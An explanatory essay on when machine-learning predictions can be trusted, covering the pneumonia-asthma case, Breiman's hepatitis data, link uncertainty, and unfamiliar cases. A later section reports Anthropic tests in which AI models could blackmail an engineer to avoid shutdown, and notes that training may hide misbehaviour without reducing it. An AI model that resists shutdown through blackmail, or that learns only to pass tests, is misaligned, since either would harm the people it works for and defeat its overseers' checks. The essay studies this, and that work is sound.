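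The researchers had also tried a program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, which was true in the data. Doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate to below average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

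Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25 per cent would die at home. A manager forecasting next winter's deaths under the same treatment should use 5 per cent. But if the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8 per cent, deaths per 100 asthma patients will rise from 5 to 25.

More testing on the hospital's old records would not reveal the danger. On those records, a forecast of 5 per cent for each asthma patient has an average Brier score of 0.0475. A forecast of 25 per cent, the figure the hospital needs for deciding whom to send home, scores 0.0875. Lower scores are better, so correcting the model would make it appear less accurate.

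The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment that made them look safe. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them correct it by changing one number.

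Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 facts about a patient, along with a few terms for pairs of facts. On 4,352 test patients it scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843, and a doctor could inspect every curve. This model too had learned that asthma lowers risk. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that early or aggressive care was again the reason.

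Being able to read a model helps only if the reader can recognise a mistake. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they might have accepted an equally misleading rule that sounded plausible. Deleting the asthma term may not fix the problem, since wheezing, another of the 46 facts, could carry some of the same pattern.

The hospital needs evidence about how patients would fare under each treatment. A randomised trial would provide it, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, changing people's care to collect better data is usually unethical. Records of who received intensive care would help, but only if enough asthma patients went without it to allow a comparison. The hospital could still use what doctors know about asthma by admitting all these patients and applying the model only to others. It would first have to check for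 similar problems among the others.

### Replies from instrumentalists and reliabilists

An instrumentalist can accept all of this and still hold that only predictive accuracy matters. On this view, the researchers tested the wrong prediction. They measured how well the model forecast deaths under the usual treatment, but they needed to know how well it forecast deaths among patients sent home. A model that passed the second test would be good enough, whatever it had learned about asthma.

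This is right when someone can run the second test. For the pneumonia model, the test would have meant sending asthma patients home and counting the deaths. Knowing the causes is valuable here because it lets doctors predict the result of an experiment they should not perform.

A reliabilist would count the model's forecasts as a source of knowledge if the process behind them is reliable. The generality problem then becomes practical, because the same model is reliable for patients who will receive the usual care but unreliable for asthma patients whom the hospital will send home because of the model's forecasts. Anyone who calls the model reliable therefore has to specify which use they mean.

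*Deep Learning and Knowledge* offers a compromise by crediting neural networks with knowing how to do something, as a person can know how to tell a good joke without being able to state the rules. Performance is enough to establish this kind of knowledge. Knowledge with a rationale also requires a theory that explains the pattern and shows its limits. For example, a theory of why a falling barometer is a good sign of rain would also explain why forcing the needle down will not make it rain.

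Hössjer and colleagues also ask for more than a reliable forecast. In their terms, the pneumonia model had learned a true proposition, that asthma patients were less likely to die. That proposition is true both in a world where asthma itself protects people and in one where intensive care does. The model's users couldn't tell which world they were in, just as a teacher may be unable to tell an able pupil from one with a helper, and the users' mistake could kill someone.

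### Explaining why something happens

Breiman argued that the more accurately a model predicts, the more reliable its information about the underlying mechanism. One of his examples used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone would survive would be wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was wrong 12.3 per cent of the time.

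The two methods also gave different results for which of the 19 measurements mattered. In the logistic regression, numbers 7 and 11 appeared important, but using only those two raised its error to 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting that everyone would survive. In the forest, numbers 12 and 17 appeared important, and either one alone gave an error of 14.3 per cent. Breiman therefore had good reason to distrust the explanation from logistic regression, the less accurate model.

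The forest had not necessarily found why patients died. Measurements 12 and 17 were so closely related that each could stand in for the other, and either could be a sign of severe disease without affecting survival. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture. So while low accuracy is a reason to reject a model's explanation, high accuracy is not enough to accept it. McCormick (2026) makes a similar argument in *Position* about the models that scientists now use to suggest mechanisms, and adds that a coherent explanation from the model is not enough either.

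Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that this difficulty comes mainly from link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain. Many people instead blame opacity, the fact that nobody can follow how a large network reaches its output. Sullivan's first example is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard move if fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of the same kind. The board ends up segregated. This shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, but even if we know how the computer moves each coin, the model explains no real city without evidence that people there move for that reason.

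Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The first detects skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another system, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient's risk. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions about whom to test, much as the pneumonia models relied on decisions about intensive care.

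The last network judged people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so its accuracy, though impressive, was very poor evidence for the theory.

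Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that the comparison with toy models such as Schelling's is misleading. A trained network, unlike a checkerboard, is based on real observations, so the dependencies it finds are not merely possible ones, though the causal mechanism behind them remains unknown. Jensen's account fits the pneumonia case better, because the link between asthma and survival was real and the researchers needed to know that intensive care had produced it. In practice, the two views lead to similar advice, which is to look for evidence outside the model.

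Opacity still mattered in the pneumonia study because the researchers couldn't see which of the network's patterns they needed to investigate. Sullivan allows for this in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), arguing that a model needs more outside validation and transparency when its errors would do more harm. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters warns against asking for too much, since scientists who work without AI also draw conclusions that might be wrong.

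How much opacity matters also depends on the scientist's aim. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of cancer research. Biologists can check a model's tumour classifications against clinical and laboratory measurements without understanding the model, but they can't use it to explain how the cancer develops because they can't match its parts to genes and processes in the cell. Ratti adds that relying on such tools can push a field towards classification and away from explanation.

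A wrong explanation may do no harm until other people act on it, for example by developing a drug against the wrong target or treating a harmless trait as a sign of disease.

### Cases unlike any in the data

The pneumonia model might also be unreliable at another hospital because of how its data recorded heart rate. For 91 per cent of patients, the records gave the heart rate as zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range that includes almost every healthy adult. At a hospital that recorded every patient's heart rate, the model would have to assess most patients using a part of its curve that was not based on any data.

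The original test could not have exposed this problem because the test patients came from the same records, but a test at the new hospital could. Where no such test is possible, a well-supported theory can sometimes take its place. An astronomer's theory, for example, covers the Arctic winters that the ancient Greeks never saw. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* adds that such a theory is also supported by evidence from other phenomena, since the observations of tides and pendulums that confirm Newton's laws also support what those laws imply about sunrise.

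Without a test or a theory, the safest policy is to have the system pass unfamiliar cases to a person. A simple check could flag any heart rate outside the recorded values, though it would miss an unusual combination of ordinary ones. Nobody can estimate how often the system will be wrong about unfamiliar cases, so the user has to plan for the worst error that could plausibly occur. A person therefore needs to review these cases when the system is choosing a dose of medicine, but not when it is recommending a film.

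### Judging an AI system's conduct

Testing how an AI system behaves raises the same problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of training Claude to behave better. Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

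The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the tests, with responses in which the AI did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

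A second, quite different set of training examples consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on these produced the same improvement on the original tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best of those compared on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the researchers had not written the stories to be about blackmail.

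A low rate of misbehaviour on one of these tests is evidence that the model rarely misbehaves in situations of that kind. The model could behave well generally, or it could have learned to refuse only when a situation resembles the test. Suppose that, before any training on similar cases, a generally well-behaved model has a 99 per cent chance of passing and a badly behaved one has a 50 per cent chance. A pass then roughly doubles the odds that the model is well behaved. If the training raises the badly behaved model's chance to 99 per cent as well, a pass doesn't change the odds.

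The separate audits are more informative because the training examples did not resemble them. The advice training carried over to these audits, which is good evidence that the model had not only learned to recognise the test. But it doesn't establish why the model behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice examples work by teaching ethical reasoning. In support, they found that when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. This shows that the quality of the advice matters, but it doesn't show what changes inside the model. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

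Asking a model is not a reliable way to find out what it can be trusted to do. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. That model never misbehaved on the original tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee that it is safe in every situation.

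A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about train times may only need it to score well on new questions of the same kind. A company that gives an AI system access to its email and payments needs tests that the developer did not train the system for, in settings where the system can take actions. It should also limit what the system can do unsupervised, since a system that carries out 10,000 tasks a day would commit about one serious misdeed daily even at a rate of one in 10,000 tasks.

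### Questions to ask before relying on a system

1. What decision will depend on the system's output, and could that decision change the outcome the system predicts?
2. Did the test cases come from the conditions in which people will use the system, and did someone check the answers against the facts?
3. How accurate is the system near the point where a different forecast would lead to a different decision?
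4. If the decision changes the outcome, what experiment or established causal knowledge shows what will happen?
5. What else could explain the system's good score, and has anyone run a test that would tell the explanations apart?
6. How will anyone notice a case unlike those in the tests, and who will handle it?
7. What would the worst plausible error cost, who would bear the cost, and could anyone undo the damage?
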